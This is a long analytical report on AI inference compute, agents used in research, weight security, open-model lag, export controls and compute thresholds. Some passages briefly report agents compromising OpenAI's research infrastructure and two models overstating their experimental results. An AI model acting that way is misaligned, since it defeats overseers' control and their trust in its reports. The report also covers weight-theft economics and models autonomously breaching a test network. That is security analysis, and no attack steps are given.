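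The 2026 figures don't separate research from other spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. If research keeps its share, research compute doubles in under eight months at that pace without diverting any chips from customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. At the 2025 shares, switching all commercial inference chips to research would therefore give OpenAI the research compute it would otherwise have seven or eight months later, and Anthropic what it would have four or five months later.

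Only a small part of research compute goes into the final training runs of released models. The share was about 12% at the Chinese developer MiniMax in 2025, excluding its video models, and Epoch AI found a similar share at OpenAI. Most of the rest goes to experiments.

### What OpenAI's researchers already use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes in unusual detail how much inference the company's own researchers use. By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The investor Tunguz puts the median at $14 a day in late March, so it rose more than 40-fold in under five months. Emberson describes the recent pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

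In the OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's inference use was about $150 in June, barely changed into July, and rose to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had just got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, the chart shows a small deployment overhang inside one company, with the typical researcher spending four times as much on inference within weeks of getting a new model. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, because the chart counts dollars and a stronger model often costs more per token.

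By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Most of the tokens went on code, technical help and monitoring runs, and very few on high-level planning. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### From chips to agents

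Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Half of that, equivalent to 870,000 H100s, is the serving fleet.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI used 480,000 chips to produce 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million tokens a second, which is about 460 per chip. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would then need about a ninth of a chip, and the serving fleet could run about 4.4 million such agents.

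That figure applies to short requests. If the fortyfold drop in output on long requests described earlier also occurs here, each agent needs 4.4 chips and the fleet runs 200,000 agents.

OpenAI's bills provide a check:

1. At least half of the researchers used $600 a day or more and a tenth used $7,000 or more, so the average was at least $940 (0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000).
2. Each researcher's agents worked 3.1 × 8 = 24.8 hours a day, so an agent-hour cost at least $38 at customer prices.
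3. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users and took in $13.1 billion, so compute was about a third of the price, or $13 an hour.
4. At $2 an hour for an H100, that pays for 6.5 chips per agent.

| Basis | Chips per agent | Agents on 870,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 0.11 | 8 million |
| Long requests | 4.4 | 200,000 |
| OpenAI researchers' bills | at least 6.5 | at most 130,000 |

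The estimate in the last row is crude, since most of OpenAI's revenue comes from subscriptions and its researchers' agents may read far more than customers' agents do. Still, it is close to the estimate for long requests, and both are far below the 8 million obtained by simply dividing token output. By the same steps used for those two estimates, Google's output of about 130 million tokens a second would keep 2.6 million agents busy on short requests, or 65,000 on long ones.

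According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips handle long requests better. If OpenAI's fleet triples in 2026 and improves at the same rate, the half that serves customers could run roughly 0.7 to 1.1 million agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made worldwide over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models.

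Internal use is far below the serving fleet's capacity. Even if all of the roughly 4,000 people OpenAI employed at the end of 2025 had been researchers using 24.8 agent-hours a day each, they would have kept only about 4,100 agents running around the clock. The serving fleet at that date could run 30 to 50 times as many. But if internal use doubles every month, it would fill that fleet in five or six months, and a fleet five times as capable in seven or eight. Unless the doubling slows soon, researchers will start competing with customers for chips.

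### What keeps chips with customers

The main obstacle is lost revenue. By Sevilla and colleagues' figures, OpenAI earned nearly three dollars in 2025 for each dollar it spent on compute for paying users. Stopping service for one month at the end of the year would have cost about $1.7 billion in revenue, and some customers would not have come back. A company needs that income to pay for its chips, and Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that profit on the tokens a company sells has to fund its experiments and training.

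Free users are the cheapest to cut off. They accounted for 40 to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025, so moving their chips to research would have raised research compute by about the same percentage, given the even split between inference and research. The company would lose subscribers and advertising revenue later. Sevilla and colleagues thought ads could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year.

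A developer does not control all the chips that run its models. Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models and serves them to its own customers, and Epoch AI's inference figure for 2024 presumably excludes what Microsoft spends on this. Business customers may also have contracts that guarantee them capacity or response times, and breaking those would mean paying refunds and losing goodwill.

Inference chips suit some kinds of AI research better than others. Running agents is inference, so serving chips can do it unchanged. They can also generate the many attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning. A large pre-training run is much harder to move to them, because it needs tens of thousands of chips constantly exchanging results over very fast links, while a serving fleet can be scattered across many sites in groups of about a rack. Most experiments are small enough to run on such groups.

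### What frees them

A serving fleet needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some sit idle at other times. If demand swung smoothly between 50% and 100% of capacity each day, a quarter of all chip-hours would be idle, and research agents could use them at night. In the 870,000-chip fleet, those chip-hours would support an average of 33,000 to 50,000 agents. The swing would be smaller if customers were spread across time zones.

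There is probably less slack than that, because demand has exceeded supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even though the largest cloud companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI also found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

Scarcity makes it easier to take chips back, however. If a 25% price rise cuts usage by 20%, revenue stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and a fifth of the chips serving those customers are free for research. Tighter rate limits, which cap each customer's usage, also free chips, but less visibly and without raising prices. A developer can also delay a model's release, so its staff don't have to share the model with the public in the meantime. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) says that Anthropic has paused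 general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers found other uses for most of the freed chips within a week, much as OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes within days. All of these chips were already doing research, so the episode doesn't show how quickly a company could take chips from customers.

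On July 20, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments. It brought the service back with heavy restrictions, and reinforcement-learning compute dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

### Agents that run out of improvements

More agents help only if they keep finding things to improve. The expenditure horizon, which METR proposed in July 2026, measures this for a given problem as the budget at which agent and human effort achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value than people only below that budget.

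The idea is partly based on a model of apple picking. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach and then finds few more, while a person works more slowly but can reach higher ones. The model explains why running a good agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already picked most of the apples the agent can reach. It also predicts that an agent's value falls as more money is spent on agents, however much work people have already done on the problem.

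METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each improvement, then raised those estimates because the contributors remembered spending longer. It settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The horizon is then the budget E that satisfies:

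**speed-up found with E dollars (in %) = E ÷ $2,500**

An agent that finds a 1.2% speed-up and then stops has a horizon of $3,000, whether it took $500 or $2,500 to get there.

METR gave each of six models up to $10,000, up to five days, and continuous access to 32 H100s. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains vanished when METR timed their programs again. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. The two best models made training about 1.5% and 1% faster.

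The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, the horizons of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fall to $120 and $160, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400. METR did not count chip costs for the human contributors, who had each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of chip time across all their records.

Experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its set-up, which gave the agents 32 chips whether they needed them or not, and expects that a more economical set-up would lower the cost without lengthening the horizon much. The agents had run short of good ideas, so with cheaper experiments they would have given up sooner, after making about the same progress. One human contributor told METR that people were also limited by "ideas, not compute."

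The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by changing the same few settings. Its best idea came from timing each step of training and finding that data loading was slow. METR had found a similar pattern in the contest's history. Of 77 records up to March 2026, four credited an AI agent, and none of these involved a deep idea, although one agent noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting for months.

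A gain of 1.5% for $10,000 is poor value, but a company with an enormous serving fleet might not care. At $2 a chip-hour, $10,000 buys 5,000 chip-hours, or about 21 seconds on 870,000 chips. The flat curve is the bigger problem, because a thousand such runs on the same program would mostly find the same improvements. A company would have to spread its agents over a thousand different programs, and frontier training code may well have that many parts to tune.

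Newer models probably do better. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR points out that an expenditure horizon exists only while returns to agents diminish faster than returns to people. Once that stops being true, the curves never cross, and AI research would be automated by many definitions.

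### Inventing a method instead of tuning one

The speedrun rewards small gains that anyone can measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent something. Epoch AI chose a recent training method, developed by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked agents that had never seen the paper that introduced it to find an improvement of the same size.

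GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the way there and Claude Fable 5 got 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of chip time. Both overstated their results, which matters a good deal for a company that wants to leave the work to thousands of agents. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Because the test has only one target method, it doesn't provide much evidence about how often agents would invent something else.

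AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached the same conclusion from two case studies on unpublished research questions. Agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. The agents lacked judgement, and more inference chips would not have fixed that.

### The experiment bottleneck

Even if agents had good ideas, each one would still need testing, and testing a training method means training a model. An agent can write the code in minutes, but the run occupies chips for hours or weeks. Once agents write most of the code, the pace of research depends increasingly on how many runs the chips can handle. OpenAI says compute is one of the limits on its progress and may matter more as other limits ease. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but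 the company's compute had also grown, so the rise can't be attributed to agents alone. Kaplan, at Anthropic, wrote in December that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Experiments would also take up most of any fleet that a company switched to internal research. If they use 80% of the chips, the middle of METR's range, 174,000 of the 870,000 serving chips are left to run agents. That is enough for 27,000 to 40,000 agents, compared with 130,000 to 200,000 if the whole fleet ran agents.

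How much this holds back research depends on whether labour can replace compute, for instance by thinking harder about which experiment to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula, research output depends on research compute K and research labour L, here with equal weights:

**output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and research labor can replace each other in AI research. When σ is well above 1, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is close to zero, the scarcer input limits output. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model gave 2.58. The other measured research compute relative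 to the size of frontier training runs, assuming that useful experiments must grow with the models, and gave about zero.

The table shows the formula's predictions if agents multiply research labour by ten, with and without the doubling of research compute that a complete switch could have given OpenAI in 2025. The middle row (σ = 0.5) is only an illustration.

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labour, same compute | Ten times the labour, twice the compute |
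|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the output | 5.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 0 | no gain | 2 times |

If labour replaces compute easily, the agents provide nearly all of the gain, and a company could run them on a small part of its fleet while still serving most customers. If it doesn't, switching chips from customers to research matters much more, but can at most double output. The data cover only four companies over eleven years, and none come from a time when agents did much of the work.

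Even the first row may overstate the benefit of large numbers of agents. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by Philip Trammell, the group's head of economics, about models of self-reinforcing AI progress. These models usually assume that doubling the number of virtual researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell argues that the work of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results limits how many researchers can usefully take part.

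Amodei announced in November 2026 that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Chips need not sit idle during the wait, since researchers can keep using the previous model, as OpenAI's did when it restricted Astra. If use inside a company jumps within weeks of a new model arriving, as it may have done at OpenAI in the summer, the wait delays the jump without making it smaller and gives staff two weeks to learn what the model can do.

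## Model weights versus access to compute

A company can move its inference chips to its own research because it has both the chips and a model's weights. A thief, or anyone who downloads an open model, gets only the weights, and a paying customer gets only the use of the chips. If most of the cost of using a model is in running it, having the weights should matter less than it used to, and having chips should matter more.

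Access to compute is probably the main constraint for someone who wants to replace a large workforce, because that takes a large amount of compute. Someone with a few valuable tasks can rent enough for a few thousand dollars and is more likely to lack a good enough model.

### What stolen or open weights are worth

Ord considers a future in which training compute stops growing at about GPT-5's level and the compute used on each task grows a hundredfold. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for every task. If training costs $1 billion and running the model for a large business costs $100 million a year, theft saves 91% of the combined cost over the first year. If each task takes 100 times more compute, running the model costs $10 billion a year and theft saves only 9%.

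Open-weight models would lose value for the same reason. Users would find them less attractive than equally capable models that got their ability from pre-training, and governments would have less reason to worry about them spreading dangerous abilities. Ord says only that the importance of weights would fall "somewhat".

The comparison with training costs makes the argument look stronger than it is, because most thieves would otherwise buy access to a frontier model rather than train one. In 2025, the compute used to serve OpenAI's paying customers cost about a third of what they paid, so someone running stolen weights on rented chips could have saved up to two-thirds of the bill. The share saved stays the same however much compute each task takes.

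Inference scaling may also make weights easier to steal. One proposed defence is to cap how much data can leave the data centre that stores the weights. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which would take 100 days to copy out under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. A model that reached the same ability with a tenth of the training compute and longer reasoning might have a third as many weights, and copying it would take about a month. Developers already have a reason to build smaller models, which are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla found that models shrank by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

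Ord makes an exception for narrow misuse. A thief who wants excellent results on a few tasks, such as getting help towards a chemical or biological weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each one. Inference scaling could then increase the risk, since a weaker model with a large inference budget might perform as well as a stronger model with an ordinary one, so more models would be capable enough to be dangerous.

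The first half of Ord's scenario has held up poorly, since OpenAI's pre-training improved quickly in 2026. When more of a model's ability is in its weights, stolen weights are more useful to a thief.

### A million workers or one hard task

If a software engineer costs $120 an hour, the estimates given earlier imply that a model doing the same work costs about 3% of that on tasks of up to a few hours, and perhaps 30% on tasks that take a person most of a week. A million full-time workers put in about 2 billion hours a year, so matching them would cost $7.2 billion a year at 3% and $72 billion at 30%.

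In December 2026, AISI provided a price for one hard task, compromising Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and its median time 15.4 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were $429 and 42.6 hours. A real attack would probably cost more, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

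| | A million workers for a year | One run on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at public prices | $7.2 billion to $72 billion | $168 |
| Cost of the compute alone | $2.4 billion to $24 billion | $56 |
| H100 chips needed | 140,000 to 1.4 million, all year | 28 chip-hours |

The last two rows assume that compute makes up a third of the price and that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. In practice, a thief could not rent just 28 chip-hours, because a frontier model's weights have to be spread across dozens of chips to produce any tokens. Renting 72 chips for 15.4 hours would cost about $2,200, or more for newer chips, and a small criminal group could pay that.

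If each task took 100 times more compute, the cheaper version of the workforce would cost $720 billion a year, slightly more than the largest cloud companies planned to spend on everything in 2026. The run on Zero Energy would cost $16,800, which a criminal group or an intelligence service could still afford for a target it cared about. Ord's argument and his exception both hold in this example.

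The choice of model mattered more than the budget, though. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Sol might have succeeded with a far larger budget, or its performance might have plateaued first. Either way, someone with $168 to spend would have gained much more from Astra's weights than from more chips.

An attacker can buy compute on Astra from OpenAI, but OpenAI can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban the account. An attacker who has the weights avoids these safeguards. For narrow misuse, this is a better reason to protect the weights than the cost of training, and it does not weaken as tasks take more compute.

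### How far open models trail

Anyone can download the weights of open models, so the benefit of stealing closed weights depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the two as of mid-2026, using five attempts per model at 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

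On the 32-step network described earlier, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and a stall does not show whether a model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

When AISI repeated the short tasks with a larger budget of 50 million tokens each, the gap did not close, and the open models still matched the same closed models as before. An open model could still catch up with a closed one that had a smaller budget, but not with one that had the same budget.

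Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of 6 to 7 months on cybersecurity in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Between January and May, the gap on Epoch AI's general capability index averaged four months, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to new tasks, since developers cannot train their models on private questions.

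Running these models can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. At one byte per weight, it takes 35 H100s just to hold them in memory, which would cost $70 an hour to rent. Few individuals could run the model at home, but a small company could rent the chips for a day for about $1,700. Most users would buy tokens from a company that hosts the model.

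At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. At those prices, $10,000 would buy about 220 full-length runs with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. People with no chips of their own can easily afford high budgets on one problem, at least up to the point where the model stops improving.

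Open weights save large-scale users less than these examples suggest. Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2 for a customer who buys nine input tokens for every output token. The cheapest open model was about 90% cheaper, but it was a small, fast version rather than DeepSeek's best. The median figure is fairly consistent with Ord's prediction that free weights would not make large-scale use cheap.

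### Attackers with small budgets

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers provide access to a company's model but not its weights, so an attacker can use a closed model without stealing anything from the developer's servers.

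The NCSC says that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. It says the software's advantages were speed, persistence and low cost. These attacks therefore show that attackers can already do damage on small budgets, but they are not examples of large budgets bringing out a model's hidden abilities.

In an Epoch AI experiment in October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. That is too expensive to do casually but cheap for anyone with a valuable target. The price of a given ability also falls several-fold a year, so more people will be able to afford such attacks.

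AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. If open models stay 6 to 7 months behind, an open model of similar ability will appear around the spring of 2027, with no safeguards that its developer can enforce. However, AISI warns that its measured gap does not predict whether open developers can reproduce the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Those jumps could lengthen the lag.

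### Countries with more chips

The claim that chips matter more than weights should apply most strongly to a country that wants AI throughout its economy, because such a country is a large-scale user. Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) makes this case about the United States and China. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute can train models almost as good. Heim expected the two countries' models to become more alike.

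Total compute is much harder to match. Heim put the American share at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. If both countries had equally good and efficient models, the United States could run more than six times as many copies. It could also try more research ideas, support more AI companies and sell more services abroad.

Chip export controls may have their strongest effect after a model is trained. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview with Heim and the historian Chris Miller, Heim said the leading systems of the time used around 20,000 chips, a number that a determined developer could probably still get. He thought the real question was whether China had enough compute to serve large numbers of users. He also expected that future training runs might need millions of chips, which could widen the gap in models again.

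Early export rules mostly targeted chips for training. Nvidia designed the H20 for sale in China, and the chip stayed within the limits while being well suited to running models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* and the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* all called for tighter controls on such chips. *The H20 Problem* also proposed that the government track chips after export.

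Ord expects the opposite effect on enforcement, because developers can spread inference across many sites and buy it from many suppliers. He thinks export controls, data centre monitoring and checks on cloud customers will all become less effective at controlling who uses AI. *Ban the H20* makes the related point that China's scattered data centres are much less of a handicap for inference than they were for training.

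Ord and Heim can both be right, because Ord describes how hard it is to deny a country some compute and Heim describes how much a country loses by having less overall. Smuggled chips in a small data centre are enough for a few difficult tasks, but not for running a million workers, which by the calculation above takes 140,000 to 1.4 million H100s.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, with the American chips more powerful on average. It argues that the right measure is whether China can concentrate enough compute, not how many chips it has in total. That seems right for training a model or making a single very large run. The Navier–Stokes run used a small part of one company's fleet, so a country with 4.6 million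 chips could do many runs of that size if it had a model good enough to benefit.

### Efficiency, rented chips and distillation

A country with more efficient models can make up for having fewer chips, but only while its lead in efficiency lasts. Some people argued after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 that more efficient models had made chip controls pointless. If a Chinese model needs a sixth as much compute for the same task, China can run as many copies as the United States on a sixth of the chips. Better algorithms alone cut the compute needed for a fixed ability about threefold a year, so a lead of about 20 months would offset Heim's gap. A lead that long is hard to keep, especially for companies that publish their weights and methods. Once American developers adopt the same methods, they can also run more copies on their larger fleet of chips.

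*DeepSeek's Lesson* adds that DeepSeek benefited from gaps in the export controls. Despite the first rules of October 2022, the company had access to chips that matched the performance of American ones, and slow updates to the rules gave buyers time to stockpile. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what properly enforced controls would do.

A company that cannot import chips may still be able to rent them in a data centre abroad, and inference makes this easier because the job can be split into small pieces. One hard task needs a few dozen chips for less than a day, which a cloud provider would have little reason to notice. A million workers would cost billions of dollars a year to run, and the provider would certainly notice a customer that large. Rules that require providers to check who their customers are should therefore work much better against large users than against small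 ones.

A Chinese developer with few chips can also publish its model's weights and let companies in other countries supply the compute. Users abroad can then use the model without using any of China's chips. This helps the developer's influence more than China's economy, since users in China still need chips to run the model.

Distillation gives a rival something close to a stronger model's weights without theft, because the rival can buy that model's answers and train on them. A million worked answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total, would cost $500,000 at Astra's public price for output. That is tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, although the rival needs a good model of its own to start from.

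In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

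Distillation mostly addresses a shortage of good models. A company that copies an ability still needs a fleet of chips to offer it to millions of people. But if the copied model also uses fewer tokens per answer, each chip can answer more requests, which eases the chip shortage too. The high cost per task that Ord describes would then protect the original developer only until a rival had bought enough answers to train its own model.

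So far, the evidence from 2026 fits the first part of Heim's argument but is a weaker test of the second. Chinese open models trail by months, as he expected. V4-Pro's price of $1.19 for 100 million tokens is evidence against a severe chip shortage in China, but a company short of chips could still charge that price by selling below cost or limiting how much each customer buys.

### Laws that count training compute

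Governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, because it is easy to estimate and once tracked capability well. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP together with a company's revenue. Neither threshold counts the inference compute used to run a finished model. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, that performs like a 10^27 FLOP model when it gets 10,000 times more inference compute. Few people could afford that much compute for every task, but someone could use it for the few tasks that matter most.

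Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference scaling weakens training-compute thresholds but does not make them useless. The question matters to MIRI's technical governance team, whose proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 14 to 25 times more inference tokens, so making up for a 1,000-fold cut would take about 2,700 to 16,000 times more. Ord's figure of 10,000 is within that range. But because scores eventually level off as token use grows, a training limit still puts some ceiling on what a model can do, as long as regulators set it low enough to allow for the gains from inference. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis does not necessarily represent MIRI's view.

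The reassurance is weakest for the narrow tasks in Ord's exception. The data come from single benchmark runs. They leave out repeated attempts with a checker to select the good ones, which Ruiloba Portilla lists as future work. Someone trying to break into a network would use that method, since success is easy to recognise. The data are also sparse, and most of the training-compute figures for closed models are estimates.

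Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about iterated distillation and amplification. The cost of reaching a fixed score on one broad index has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, or about 27 with an outlier excluded, so good training data is getting much cheaper to produce. The data don't establish whether any developer is using iterated distillation and amplification.

Better methods may be weakening the thresholds at least as fast as longer reasoning is. According to Kaplan, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even if their users use little inference compute.

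Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models further trained to make good use of long reasoning. This would cover more of the risky models but make the rules more complicated. Regulators could instead test models' capabilities with large inference budgets. The EU's AI Act lets its AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and the accompanying code of practice requires developers to take inference compute into account. Ord says that SB 53 would not allow California to switch to a test of capabilities.

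## How sudden the gains at deployment could be

Writers on the deployment overhang talk of a jolt, a shock or a blunted impact, and rarely say how large a change would qualify. A ratio makes the question measurable:

**suddenness = useful AI work per day three months after a model's first use ÷ useful AI work per day just before it**

Useful work means finished tasks, weighted by how long each would take a person. The ratio differs between the company that made the model and its customers, because staff usually get a model first. The three-month window is arbitrary, but few institutions could adapt in that time.

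New chips raise the ratio even without a new model. If OpenAI triples its compute over 2026, that compute will grow 1.3-fold in an average quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, or about 1.5-fold a quarter. A release is sudden only to the extent that it raises the ratio faster than those rates.

OpenAI's own figures, given earlier, come close to an inside measurement of these gains. The hours its research agents worked per day of human work more than tripled in under three months in mid-2026, when staff probably first got Astra. But agent-hours don't measure finished tasks, and staff were presumably also learning to use agents better.

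A new model usually takes over chips that were already running its predecessor, so total work rises only to the extent that the new model does more per chip. But work on tasks the old model could not do at all starts from zero, and a modest rise in the total can hide its growth.

### Four releases on the illustrative fleet

Half of the illustrative fleet of 2 million copies serves customers and half does research, about the split at OpenAI in 2025. The customers' half does 1 million units of work a day, where a unit is the daily output of one copy of the old model. Then a new model arrives, and each copy of it does three units a day because it fails less often and handles longer tasks. The tripling is a made-up figure, and the number of chips stays fixed. The company moves a chip to the new model once that chip would do more work with it than with the old one. Until then, the company reserves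 a tenth of the chips for tasks that only the new model can do.

The table shows the work done for customers, in millions of units a day.

| Release | After 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Largest rise within 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, same compute per task | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 times, at launch |
| Same gain, 100 times the compute per task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
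| Same costly model, 10 times cheaper each year | 0.91 | 0.93 | 3.0 | 1.8 times, from month 18 on |
| Costly model kept inside, cheap successor released after a year | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 times, at month 12 |

The compute-intensive model lowers total output at first. Each copy does three units of work a day but occupies chips that could run 100 old copies, so reserving a tenth of the chips for it replaces 100,000 old copies with 1,000 new ones. A company would still do this if the new tasks were valuable enough. It could also put all 1,000 copies on one problem, as OpenAI did with 10,000 agents in September, and might get a startling result even if total output stayed flat.

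If the costly model gets ten times cheaper each year, it overtakes the old one in work per chip after about 18 months. Work then grows 1.8-fold a quarter until a task needs no more compute than it used to. That rate isn't far above the growth that new chips already bring. This assumes that the price falls entirely because the model uses less compute. At the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, the switch would take 3.2 years, and longer if the old model also got cheaper.

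Outsiders get the most warning from this third release because they can try the new ability 18 months before it changes the total. When the better model costs no more than the old one, their only warning is whatever the company publishes or lets others test before launch.

When the company releases a model after a year of secrecy, its customers' work triples, just as it would with a cheap model, and they never see the costly version. If the company finishes the successor in month nine and tests it for three months, work in the research half triples in month nine and customers' work triples in month twelve.

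### What takeoff models assume about a copy's cost

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI that speeds up research to AI far beyond human ability. Anyone modeling takeoff has to assume something about how much compute each copy of the AI uses, and they usually do so with little discussion.

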